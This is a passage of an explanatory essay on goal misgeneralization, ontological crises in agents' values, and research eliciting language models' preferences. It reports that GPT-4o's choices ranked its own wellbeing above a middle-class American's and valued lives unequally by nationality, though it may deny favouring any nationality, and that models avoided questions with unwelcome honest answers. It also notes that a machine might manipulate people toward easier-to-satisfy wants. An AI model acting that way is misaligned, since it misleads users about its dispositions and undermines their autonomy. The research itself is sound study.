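The ambiguity would shrink if training included more levels in which the goals conflict. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a way to find such levels automatically. Standard training aims for the highest average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. If reaching the coin is worth 1 and only 1% of levels have it away from the end, a network that always ignores the coin loses at most 0.01 on average. Real training is never perfect, so it may well stop at such a network.

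*Minimax regret* training aims to improve the network's performance on its worst levels rather than its average performance. The network's *regret* in a level is the highest total reward any policy could get there minus the total the network gets. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the regret is high and gives the network more of them. For a network that ignores coins, regret is 0 when the coin is at the end of the level and can be as high as 1 when it isn't, so the adversary would choose levels with moved coins. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training gets within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the network's average reward is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels. Standard training lacks the corresponding guarantee when the levels that distinguish the goals are rare enough.

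They tested this in three small grid games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues, though not in CoinRun. In one, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. With standard training, the mouse continued to favour the corner until about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods worked with 1%, and some worked with less. In a second game, the cheese was usually on a dish, and 1% was enough even for standard training. The share of levels needed therefore varies from game to game, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule.

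The best method combined an adversary that could edit levels with a program that calculated each level's highest possible score. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000. But such a calculation is rarely available outside simple games. When the adversary had to estimate the highest possible score from the network's own past results, the method did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests. The network rarely did well by chance in levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated how much better the network could have done there.

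This kind of training also makes an observer's task easier. If a mouse finds the cheese wherever it is, an observer can infer that the mouse detects something about the cheese. However, the adversary can only use levels it can find or create. When the original levels always had the cheese in the corner, the method succeeded only if the adversary could move the cheese. The scoring program must also reward the right thing in the new levels. If every coin in every possible level were round and yellow, a network that pursued anything round and yellow would have no regret, and neither the adversary nor an observer could tell it from one that pursued coins.

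## An agent whose model of the world is replaced

The coin network could not keep learning, but an agent that can may discover that the model in which it framed its goals is wrong. *Ontological crisis*, an article on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a believer who loses her faith in God. Many of her goals came from her old view of the world, so she has to rebuild them.

An agent's *ontology* is the set of states and entities that make up its model of the world. The agent faces an *ontological crisis* when it adopts a new ontology in which its old goals have no clear meaning. Research on these crises is about what should happen to the agent's values, whereas reverse Bayesianism describes how a discovery changes an agent's beliefs.

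In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that uses classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all.

The agent would avoid the crisis if it cared only about its own inputs, such as the reading on a thermometer, because the possible readings are the same under either theory. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people build agents to change the world, and an agent that cares only about the reading could just as well satisfy its preference by holding the thermometer over a candle.

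### Translating a goal from one model to another

The old model, O₀, and the new one, O₁, each have a finite number of hidden states. In each model, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other under action x, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The actions and possible readings stay the same, so only the states differ.

The agent's utility function U scores every state in O₀. To score the states in O₁, de Blanc looks for a map φ from each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The new state's score is the average of U over the old states, weighted by that distribution.

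He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match their states one to one. He therefore looks for a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones, and chooses the pair that best lets each model stand in for the other. For example, the agent can predict the result of an action in O₁ directly. It can also translate its state into O₀, predict the result there and translate that back. The two predictions should agree as closely as possible, and so should the sensor readings that the models predict for matching states. In symbols, φ and ψ should minimise

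Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. It is 0 when the approximation is perfect, and it grows as the approximation gives less probability to what the model predicts. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each sensor term, so the sizes of the matrices don't match, but de Blanc's explanation makes the intended version clear.)

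His example is an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end, so U is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares.

No map makes the two models match perfectly, because three moves from the left end reach the right end in the old model but not in the new one. De Blanc used a program that starts with random maps and improves them in small steps. It found several maps that no small change would improve, and the table shows the best one from ten runs. He considered only the goal of standing at the right end, but the same map can translate other goals.

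| New square | Old square it maps to | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third square | Value if each step right was worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The agent that wanted to reach the right end still goes there, as most people would expect. De Blanc mentions one barely plausible alternative, that the agent should stop one square short because the corridor is longer than it thought. The map rules this out because only square 5 gives the reading for the right end.

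An agent that wanted the third square poses a harder problem. In the old corridor, that square was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, the first description fits square 3 and the second fits square 4. The map sends the agent to square 4, but nothing in its past behaviour favours that choice, because the two descriptions had always coincided, as the coin and the right-hand end of the level had. If its programmers chose the third square because it was two steps from a door on the left, the agent will stand in the wrong place.

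De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is a fair description of the old corridor, where even the middle squares translate back to themselves at least 85% of the time. But the new middle square does so only 28% of the time, because the old model has no corresponding square.

### Objections to the method

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. A LessWrong reader objected that an agent rarely needs to search for a map, because the evidence for a new theory usually shows how it relates to the old one. For example, special relativity changed which velocities are possible, but it also provided a rule for combining them.

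However, knowing how two theories are related may not settle what to value. In another example from LessWrong, an agent wants to maximise pleasure over time and believes, as Newton did, that time passes at the same rate for everyone. Then it learns about relativity. If a happy person has 50 years left by their own watch and spends them on a ship travelling at 87% of the speed of light, those years last about 100 years by clocks on Earth. If the agent measures pleasure by Earth's clocks, it should send happy people away at great speed. If it instead adds up the pleasure people experience by their own watches during the next century on Earth, it should forbid them to move. The agent now understands how the two measures are related, but its old goal didn't distinguish them.

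The reader who thought that agents rarely need to search for a map also worried that translated goals would be too coarse. Suppose an agent thinks a line has ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and values each at its number. It then discovers that each position consists of ten smaller ones, numbered 0 to 99 in all. If positions 30 to 39 all map to the old position 3, the agent is indifferent between them, although it would presumably prefer 39. Another reader replied that de Blanc's maps are probabilistic, so values can change gradually. The corridor example supports this reply, since an agent that valued each step to the right gives the new middle square a value of 1.5, halfway between its neighbours.

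The first reader's own solution was to consider every utility function whose average over each group of ten equals the old value, and choose the most plausible. This requires further preferences about which utility functions are plausible, for instance that they should be smooth, symmetrical or simple. A preference for smooth functions would favour (x − 4.5)/10, which averages 3 over positions 30 to 39. The old goal supplies only ten equations for a hundred unknown values, so the further preferences have to settle the remaining ninety degrees of freedom.

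Sometimes two maps fit equally well. Suppose an agent can flip the switch of a lamp in a sealed room and wants the lamp on, but nothing it can observe depends on the lamp. Its model has two states, on and off, and the switch changes each into the other. Exchanging the two states leaves every prediction the same, so a map that turns "on" into "off" fits as well as one that keeps them as they are. Even if the new model were an exact copy of the old one, de Blanc's criterion would allow the agent to end up wanting the lamp off. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror image, except that a single link to something observable, such as an electricity meter, would make the correct map fit better.

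In other cases no map fits well. The method returns the best-scoring map, however bad its score, and has no threshold at which the agent should stop and ask for help. If the old model predicts a sensor reading that the new one rules out, every map's score is infinite and the method can't choose between them.

Other LessWrong readers doubted that a well-designed agent would face the crisis. Its programmers could define its beliefs and goals over a large class of models, and new evidence would change only the probabilities of those models. If the class contained corridors of every length, and U were 1 at the right end of each, discovering a fifth square would be ordinary learning. An agent with a rich enough class of classical models might even explain quantum observations by supposing that a vast classical machine produces them. An agent with a poorer class would become increasingly confused,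 but in both cases the utility function would still apply.

Such an agent avoids translating its goals only because its programmers have already decided what those goals mean in every model it could adopt. De Blanc suggests something similar for practical use: the programmer specifies utilities for one model, and a program translates them to all the others before the agent starts running. The utility function may also stop matching what the programmers intended. For example, an agent that believes in the vast classical machine might try to control the temperature of atoms somewhere in that machine and let the room go cold.

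According to Wei Dai, in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, people mostly avoid translating their goals. They keep their old model and goals, and add rules for consulting the new physics in special cases. An engineer may use relativity to correct a satellite's clock and still want to be home by six. But this works only while the old model is good enough for everyday purposes, which it no longer is for the believer who has lost her faith.

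### Someone who cares about ghosts

So far the agent has replaced its own model, but the same difficulty arises when an observer with a better model tries to work out what someone else wants. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that people mostly care about *latent variables*, the parts of their models that they infer rather than observe directly. For example, someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to actually be happy, not just to believe that the friend is, even though they will never find out.

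Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy. The observer's better model contains no ghosts, so nothing in it corresponds to what she wants. The observer could use her model to help her, but the help may then rest on false predictions, and her goal may have no meaning in the better model. The *pointers problem* is to work out what, if anything, a latent variable in one model corresponds to in the world or in another model. Of the three readings of "prefers", the one under her own description is clear enough, but a de re report has nothing to refer to.

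Her behaviour may not even show that she cares about ghosts. Suppose she leaves food at her ancestors' graves. She thinks their ghosts will be content with probability 0.9 if she does and 0.3 if she doesn't. Contented ghosts are worth 1 to her, and the food costs her 0.2, so leaving food is worth 0.7 and not leaving it 0.3. But her choices would be the same if she cared nothing for ghosts and valued leaving food itself at 0.9, before the cost, and not leaving it at 0.3. Like the gatherer that couldn't tell ripe berries from wax ones, she acts on averages over what she can't observe, so her choices fit both explanations as long as her beliefs stay the same.

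The predictions differ once she learns that there are no ghosts. If she cared about ghosts, she should stop leaving food, since doing so now only loses her 0.2. If she valued the custom for itself, she should carry on. A change of model can therefore be evidence about an earlier preference, much as a change in the mixture of berries was for the gatherer. But it is good evidence only if the discovery leaves her other values unchanged.

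A review posted beneath Wentworth's article suggests a way to give her a goal that applies whichever model proves true. Her utility function would depend on a rough, fixed model that leaves many details unspecified. Every detailed theory she might adopt would include an interpretation, a map from its states to those of the rough model. She could then learn much about the world without revising her goal. But the review notes that two theories may predict the same observations and still interpret them differently, as in the case of the lamp, and it leaves open how an agent should deal with this.

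### Concepts that survive a change of model

Wentworth thinks some concepts are less fragile than the concept of a ghost. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that trees share a pattern, since examining one tree reveals something about others. A later paper, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), proves conditions under which a concept in one model is certain to have a counterpart in another.

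Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent variable that explains everything the observations have in common, so once its value is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his may be, if and only if the value of her variable can be determined from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

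This condition is necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable. Knowing X₁ already accounts for any information it carries about X₂, and the same is true in reverse. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, Alice must be able to work out her variable from either observation alone.

Temperature meets the condition well. Either of two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium is enough to determine the temperature, and once it is known, the details of one part give no information about the other. This should help de Blanc's physicist, as long as both theories make the same predictions about the gas. By contrast, 1,000 flips of a coin don't determine its exact bias, though they usually show which way the coin leans. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, two batches of 1,000 flips will have the same majority about 98% of the time, so any model that explains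 what the batches have in common must come close to determining that majority. A preference about which way the coin leans should therefore survive a change of model better than one about the fourth decimal place of its bias.

Wentworth and Lorell point out that variables meeting the condition don't always exist. Even when one does, its counterpart may not be what the agent cared about. Suppose the woman thinks that contented ghosts send both good dreams and good harvests, and that each is a sure sign of their mood. If the two do go together, an observer may find that mild weather causes both. By the theorem, the mood of her ghosts is then a function of the weather, but it would be strange to conclude that she had wanted mild weather all along.

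### Demski's variations

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Abram Demski distinguishes several difficulties that go by that name. People can't evaluate options well enough for their judgements to be the final target. Designers can't fully specify human values, so they need a brief way to direct a machine towards them. Behaviour fits many sets of values, the machine's model may not match the person's, and a machine told to satisfy people might manipulate them into wanting something easier to satisfy. He thinks Wentworth was mainly describing the mismatch between models.

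Demski's own example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose people couldn't grasp this more detailed model, and a machine that had no concept of depression was trying to help them get rid of it. The machine shouldn't try to convince them that depression has been cured, or use their cruder model, which would make its help less effective.

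Wentworth looks for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski doubts that a good translation always exists and would rather the machine recognised when it had failed. He suggests starting from the standards of the people it is helping. They might reasonably believe that an expert who had developed better treatments could judge how depressed someone was better than they could. Similarly, the machine should use models that, by those people's own standards, track what they care about. This seems a better test than de Blanc's, because a model can predict sensor readings perfectly and still leave out what mattered to the agent.

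Demski also explains that a world without ghosts is no problem for someone who just wants any ghosts to be happy, because she can keep that wish and has no ghosts to please. He therefore imagines a person whose whole moral outlook, including her reasons for being honest and working hard, depends on pleasing her ancestors' ghosts. Even this is manageable if she already has a settled view of what would matter in a world without ghosts. The problem is serious if she would have some reaction to the news but doesn't now trust that it would be a good one.

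He describes three ways she might respond, and the discussion under Wentworth's post adds a fourth. Suppose she has so far left food at the graves, avoided lying because her ancestors would be ashamed of her, and danced because she enjoys it.

| After learning that there are no ghosts, she | Leaves food? | Avoids lying? | Dances? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the explanation and keeps her other values | No | Yes | Yes |
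| Drops every value that she explained by ghosts | No | No | Yes |
| Keeps what she would have come to value anyway | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes |
| Reinterprets pleasing her ancestors as honouring them | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four responses are compatible with how she has lived. Another LessWrong reader thought the problem was less serious than it looks, because few of a person's values depend on the belief that supposedly justifies them. Someone who protects her family will probably keep doing so. This is plausible, and an observer could look for evidence before she learns the truth. If she thinks the ghosts sleep during the day but is just as honest during the day as at night, her honesty probably doesn't depend on their watching, which would count against the response in which she gives up honesty.

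### What earlier preferences settle

Earlier preferences determine an informed preference more fully in some cases than in others, depending on how the new concept affects the things the agent already valued. The sailor's earlier preferences determined his informed preference, because learning about ascorbic acid didn't change what he valued. Relativity split something the agent valued for its own sake into two things the agent had never had to compare. The woman with the ghosts lost the thing she valued and has to decide what, if anything, should replace it.

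When a concept splits, the agent's earlier behaviour can still limit what its new values could be. If the agent valued the old category at what its members were worth to it on average, the new values must preserve that average, as the values of ripe and wax berries had to. An agent that valued the old position 3 at 3 can't now value all ten of the positions inside it at 50. But this limit assumes that learning the distinction doesn't itself change the agent's values. The believer, for example, may decide that her old goals were a mistake. Past behaviour therefore narrows the candidates only if we assume something about how the agent's values develop, and we can't confirm that assumption from past behaviour.

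Who should choose among the remaining candidates depends on whose goal it was. The corridor agent's goal served its programmers' purposes, so they should say which square they meant. If nobody can ask them, De Blanc's map is a reasonable default. The woman's goals are her own, so she should choose. Demski's worry about her first reaction is a reason to give her time and help thinking it through, not to let someone else decide. The way the helper presents the alternatives may still affect her choice. A machine that will later have to satisfy her is a poor choice for presenting them, because it would benefit from steering her towards whatever is easiest to provide.

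Wentworth and Demski disagreed in the discussion about how much a general method could decide. Wentworth expected one to find most correspondences between models and to report an error when none existed, though he accepted that there was no obviously correct way to handle those errors. Demski thought the agent's own preferences should determine how to handle a mismatch, so nobody should impose a solution from outside. The example of the agent that wanted the third square gives Demski some support. De Blanc's method would report no error there because it found a fairly good map, but that map might still send the agent to the wrong square. Nobody could safely leave routine cases to a method unless it reported rival interpretations as well as failures.

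Some agents can't take part in the choice. The coin network can't judge whether "coin" or "right-hand end" better describes its original goal, and training it further would change that goal without revealing any such judgement. Whoever picks a candidate for such an agent is deciding what it should want from now on.

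## Language models choosing between outcomes

An observer can only watch the coin network's moves, but can ask a language model, a program trained to continue text, which of two outcomes it prefers. The answers are surprisingly orderly. But the observer writes both options, and a model can rank two phrases whether or not it has a concept of what either describes.

### Fitting a scale to forced choices

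In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. The researchers asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to reply only with "A" or "B". They usually sent each prompt ten times, because a model's replies vary, and also swapped the order of the options. The model receives nothing either way, so Samuelson's rule about what people take when they could have had something else applies only loosely.

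Asking about every pair of 500 outcomes would take 124,750 questions, even without repeats. The researchers' program therefore concentrates on pairs whose order still looks uncertain and uses the answers to place all the outcomes on one scale. It assumes that the utility of an outcome x varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

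P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are equal, the probability is 50%.

Suppose a model answers each question 20 times, ten in each order. It chooses the fall in poverty over the kayak in 17 answers and the kayak over the $10 in 14. If every outcome has a variance of 0.5, the square root equals 1. Since Φ(1.04) is 0.85 and Φ(0.52) is 0.70, the fall in poverty must be 1.04 above the kayak, and the kayak 0.52 above the $10. With the $10 at zero, the three means are 1.56, 0.52 and 0. These means also predict the comparison that wasn't used to calculate them. The model should choose the fall in poverty over the $10 with probability Φ(1.56), or 94%, which is about 19 times in 20.

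If the model instead chose the $10 in 12 of those 20 answers, its majority choices would form a cycle, and no set of means could reproduce all three. With equal variances, the best fit gives the three choices probabilities of 63%, 48% and 62%, whereas the model made them 85%, 70% and 40% of the time. A poor fit is therefore evidence that the model has no single ranking.

### What the scales show

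Mazeika and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a general knowledge test were more decisive and had fewer cycles. For the largest models, the chance of a cycle among three outcomes was below 1%. For a model answering at random, the chance would be 25%, since two of the eight possible results of three comparisons are cycles. The fitted utilities also predicted unseen choices better in larger models.

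For the larger models, the utility of a gamble was close to the average utility of its possible outcomes. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity, and these worked better on larger models. As with the coin network, this shows that the activity contains information about utility, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information to choose.

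The most widely discussed results concern how models value human lives. The researchers had models compare different numbers of people in different groups, and fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b for each group. They calculated from these curves that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Its choices also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They point out that the same model may deny favouring any nationality if asked directly.

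The size of such an exchange rate depends heavily on the slope a. Suppose one life in the second country has a utility 1.15 higher than one life in the first. If a is 0.5 for both countries, the rate is e^(1.15/0.5), or about ten to one. If a is 0.25, it is about a hundred to one. If the number of people has little effect on a model's choices, a will be small, so the model can appear to value one nationality far more than another when it has only a moderate tendency to choose that nationality's name.

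### Order and wording

To check that the utilities didn't depend on wording, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, changed the labels "A" and "B", and placed the questions after long passages of computer code. In GPT-4o and its smaller version, the utilities from the different versions correlated strongly, which rules out a ranking based on English spelling. But the outcomes range from receiving a kayak to a devastating asteroid strike, so the correlation could be strong even if many choices between outcomes of similar value changed.

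The order of the options had a clearer effect. When its preference was weak, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over both orders counts either habit as choosing each outcome half the time. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the habit as how the model expresses indifference when it isn't allowed to say "neither". Their evidence is that averaging makes the utilities predict unseen choices better.

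That evidence is weaker than it looks, because cancelling a bias towards one letter should improve the predictions whatever causes the bias. A model might answer "A" because it values the two outcomes equally, or because it has no concept of either. After averaging, both cases appear in the data as indifference, so the observer can't distinguish them.

### One ordering or several

Mazeika and colleagues treat inconsistent answers as noise around one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) proposes that a model may switch between several consistent rankings. Suppose a model ranks three outcomes A > B > C in a third of its answers, B > C > A in another third and C > A > B in the rest. It then chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. These majority preferences form a cycle, although each ranking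 is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same effect in voting in the eighteenth century.

Seven models compared every pair from lists of 50 items, in both orders and four wordings. They chose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should kill, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

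Their general test relies on a condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*. If a model usually chooses i over j and j over k, it should choose i over k at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. The models violated this condition more than sampling error could explain in nearly every combination of model and task, and they still did so when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed.

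However, the condition follows only if the noise is the same for every item, and Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome have its own variance. Suppose three outcomes have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 2. A language model would then choose the first over the second 92% of the time, the second over the third 69% of the time and the first over the third only 83% of the time. These choices violate the condition even though they come from a single ranking, so the test doesn't refute the earlier model. The cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman is better evidence against a single ranking, because no choice of variances can produce a cycle of majorities.

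Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of rankings. The model uses ranking k with probability π_k, answers at random with probability α_k, and otherwise compares the two items' scores θ in that ranking:

P(i ≻ j) = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) s(θ_ik − θ_jk)],

where s is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve much like Φ. The mixture predicted unseen choices better than a single ranking did. On the runaway-car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings went from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, with 2.6 for human answers. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, though, one ranking received virtually all the weight.

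Chawla and colleagues suggest that the rankings reflect the many value systems in a model's training data. But OLMo 3 7B needed about 4.9 rankings for the populations of cities, which don't depend on values. Those rankings more likely reflect different ways of guessing, such as by a city's fame or its state's size. Several rankings of moral outcomes could likewise come from different ways of guessing which answer the question calls for.

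Numerical answers allow a stricter test of consistency than rankings, because the numbers must agree arithmetically. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of what a person wants and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. In some questions, they asked for the most the person would pay for an item. In others, they listed prices for two items and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between the two.

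Suppose a model is asked for the most a traveller would pay for each of two flights, and it outputs $400 for one listed at $300 and $550 for one listed at $420. The flights are then worth $100 and $130 more than they cost, so the second could cost $30 more before the traveller stopped preferring it. If the model outputs $80 when asked for this margin directly, that is $50 more than its first two answers imply. The values that best fit all three answers are $383 and $567, which leave an error of about $17 on each. Ford and colleagues calculate this remaining error over many questions, after averaging repeated replies to remove noise.

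They found large, persistent inconsistencies in all three settings, especially between the two kinds of question. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so the result doesn't directly concern the models' own preferences. The result also assumes that a person values money in the same way whatever they buy. Still, it is a reason not to treat a number from one kind of question as a quantity stored in the model, since a differently worded question about the same quantity may give another number.

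### Whether favoured outcomes work as incentives

Someone who really wants an outcome will usually make some effort to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models do the same in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four domains: saving the lives of people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and adopting policies. The utilities predicted which of two outcomes a model would choose, in pairs not used in the fitting, with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and at least 0.889 in every domain.

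Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The researchers compared entries written for an outcome in the top third of that model's own ranking with entries written for one in the bottom third. Three other language models, which did not see the promise, judged which entry was better. The researchers also changed the prompt in other ways to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice.

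| First prompt compared with second | How often the judges preferred the first entry | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome, low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal to make an effort, no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer, "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The first row combines 8,400 pairs of entries. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit from the favoured outcome, but the appeal to make an effort helped in 25. A larger difference in utility didn't help, nor did letting the models reason before they wrote an essay.

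In three of the domains even the low-ranked outcomes saved lives, so the models may have had preferences and still written equally well for each outcome, as a person can prefer one charity to another and write equally good applications for both. It is harder to explain in this way why the models wrote no better when the prize was saving 1,000 people than when nothing was at stake. The models may also not have treated the sponsor as real. They wrote worse when the prize was harmful, so they didn't ignore the promise entirely, but training to avoid harmful requests might produce that effect without any wish to prevent the outcome.

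The experiment shows that an outcome can be high in such a ranking without being a goal that the model works towards in other settings. The model may still have a narrower disposition to choose that outcome when offered a choice. Because of the cost, Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models. They mention a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their performance on other tasks.

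### Making models do what they choose

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave choices a consequence by having twenty models choose between two tasks and then start the one they had chosen. In one experiment, the options were a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting five or ten temperatures. Half the tasks were tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, and half were creative, like writing metaphors. When tasks were compared at the same output length, models were usually more likely to choose the shorter version of a tedious task than of a creative one. This difference was larger in more capable models.

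In a second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers took 180 questions from Quora. They also let models write freely and had a program compose 20 questions that would prompt similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all the others. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Other things being equal, a model would choose such a question only about 14% of the time.

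A third experiment used professional tasks from nine industries. Models preferred scientific and technical work to real estate, though they agreed with each other less about these tasks than about the questions. The researchers stopped the models after about 300 *tokens* (words or parts of words), but the models didn't know this would happen.

Here too, several models strongly tended to choose the first option or the second, whatever it was. Wang and colleagues estimated this bias separately and removed it from the scores. More capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences among the questions. This pattern weakened moderately when the researchers left out the most biased models, and it was then statistically significant on only one of two measures of correlation. For the professional tasks, it was not significant on either measure.

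These choices are better evidence than a ranking of kayaks and asteroid strikes, because the model at least has to act on them. But the model chooses from descriptions, whereas the mink tries both options and then returns to one. The experimenters therefore can't be sure that the model's choice depends on what the task is like. For example, the researchers derived the leisure questions from models' own writing, so models might choose them because they want to reflect on silence or memory, or because the questions resemble text that models readily produce. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that features they didn't label might explain some of the preferences they found.

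Decisions about patients allow a more precise comparison of models' choices with their statements. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave models clinical cases and asked separately for the probability that the patient had a disease and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then estimated how heavily each model weighed different mistakes. A model that treats missing a disease as four times as bad as a false alarm should prefer diagnosing the disease to ruling it out once the probability it gives exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the model's stated view is that a missed disease is nine times as bad, the threshold should be 10%.

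The models' decisions were fairly consistent with some set of costs, but all the models had difficulty describing those costs accurately or adopting different ones when the researchers specified them. The method assumes that a model bases its decision on the probability it reports. Like economists, the researchers need to separate beliefs from preferences, but they ask the model what it believes instead of assuming that its beliefs are true.

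In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) used 15 standard tests to measure models' concern for themselves, others, equality and the environment. They also had the models play three games in which what is good for a player conflicts with what is good for the group. The tests didn't consistently predict play, but estimates of the models' preferences and of habits such as short-sighted planning, made from one game, helped to predict play in the others. So models' choices have some stable structure across settings, and an observer is more likely to find it by studying similar decisions than by asking about preferences in isolation.

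### What a ranked phrase shows about a concept

None of this shows whether a model that ranks "You receive a kayak" has a preference about kayaks. Its training text contains many sentences about kayaks, most of them cheerful, and few cheerful sentences about asteroid strikes. A model that ranked phrases by how pleasant the text around them usually is would produce rankings with few cycles. Its rankings would also be similar in French and Chinese, because French and Chinese writers like and dislike many of the same things.

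In a further test, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios in which one situation tends to lead to another, as hard work may lead to a promotion. Larger models valued the earlier situation roughly in proportion to the chance of a good result. When the researchers substituted unrealistic chances, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the models' values no longer fitted those chances. This suggests that the ranking reflects which situations lead to which. But people also tend to write about causes and their effects together, so associations between words might produce the same pattern.

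A useful control would be to rank invented items beside real ones. A researcher could add "You receive a brindlecot" and "You receive a tarvish", and ask every question in both orders. If the model's answers about the invented items were random, about 25% of sets of three invented items would form a cycle. If it ranked them as consistently as kayaks and horses, and its utilities predicted unseen choices between them equally well, consistency alone could not be evidence that it has a concept of a kayak. Mazeika and colleagues' checks on wording don't make this comparison, because they rephrase the question without adding invented items.

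A consistent ranking of invented items wouldn't show that a model lacks the concepts behind the real ones. A person might also prefer a brindlecot to a tarvish because it sounds more like an animal, and people who dislike surprises might rank both below $10. The researcher would also need to compare "kayak" with a brindlecot, explained in the prompt as a narrow boat for one person with a double-bladed paddle, and with the same description given without a name. All three should have about the same utility if the ranking depends on the thing described, but the unnamed boat's utility should differ from that of "kayak" if the ranking depends on the word.

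Jung and Gonen (2026) tested how language models respond to invented terms. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, they recombined parts of real names to build 62,411 names for things that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of more than 2 trillion tokens of text. They then asked models about these names and counted how often a model answered as if the thing were real, instead of declining or saying that it didn't know.

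Six models declined in 16.2% of answers when asked whether the thing existed, but in 33.4% when asked what the name meant. The overall rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The models that declined most often also tended to decline more often when asked about real things, so part of the difference between models is general caution.

Asking a model which of two outcomes it prefers is closer to the second kind of question. The wording presupposes that both outcomes make sense, and the model isn't allowed to answer that it doesn't recognise one. So at least some models would probably rank invented items without objecting, though Jung and Gonen didn't ask for rankings. Some of the names they used would make poor controls, however, because a control needs names whose parts reveal nothing about the item. A model can sensibly rank the Melbourne festival by what it knows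 about Melbourne and short films, just as a person could.

### Borrowing a concept from other speakers

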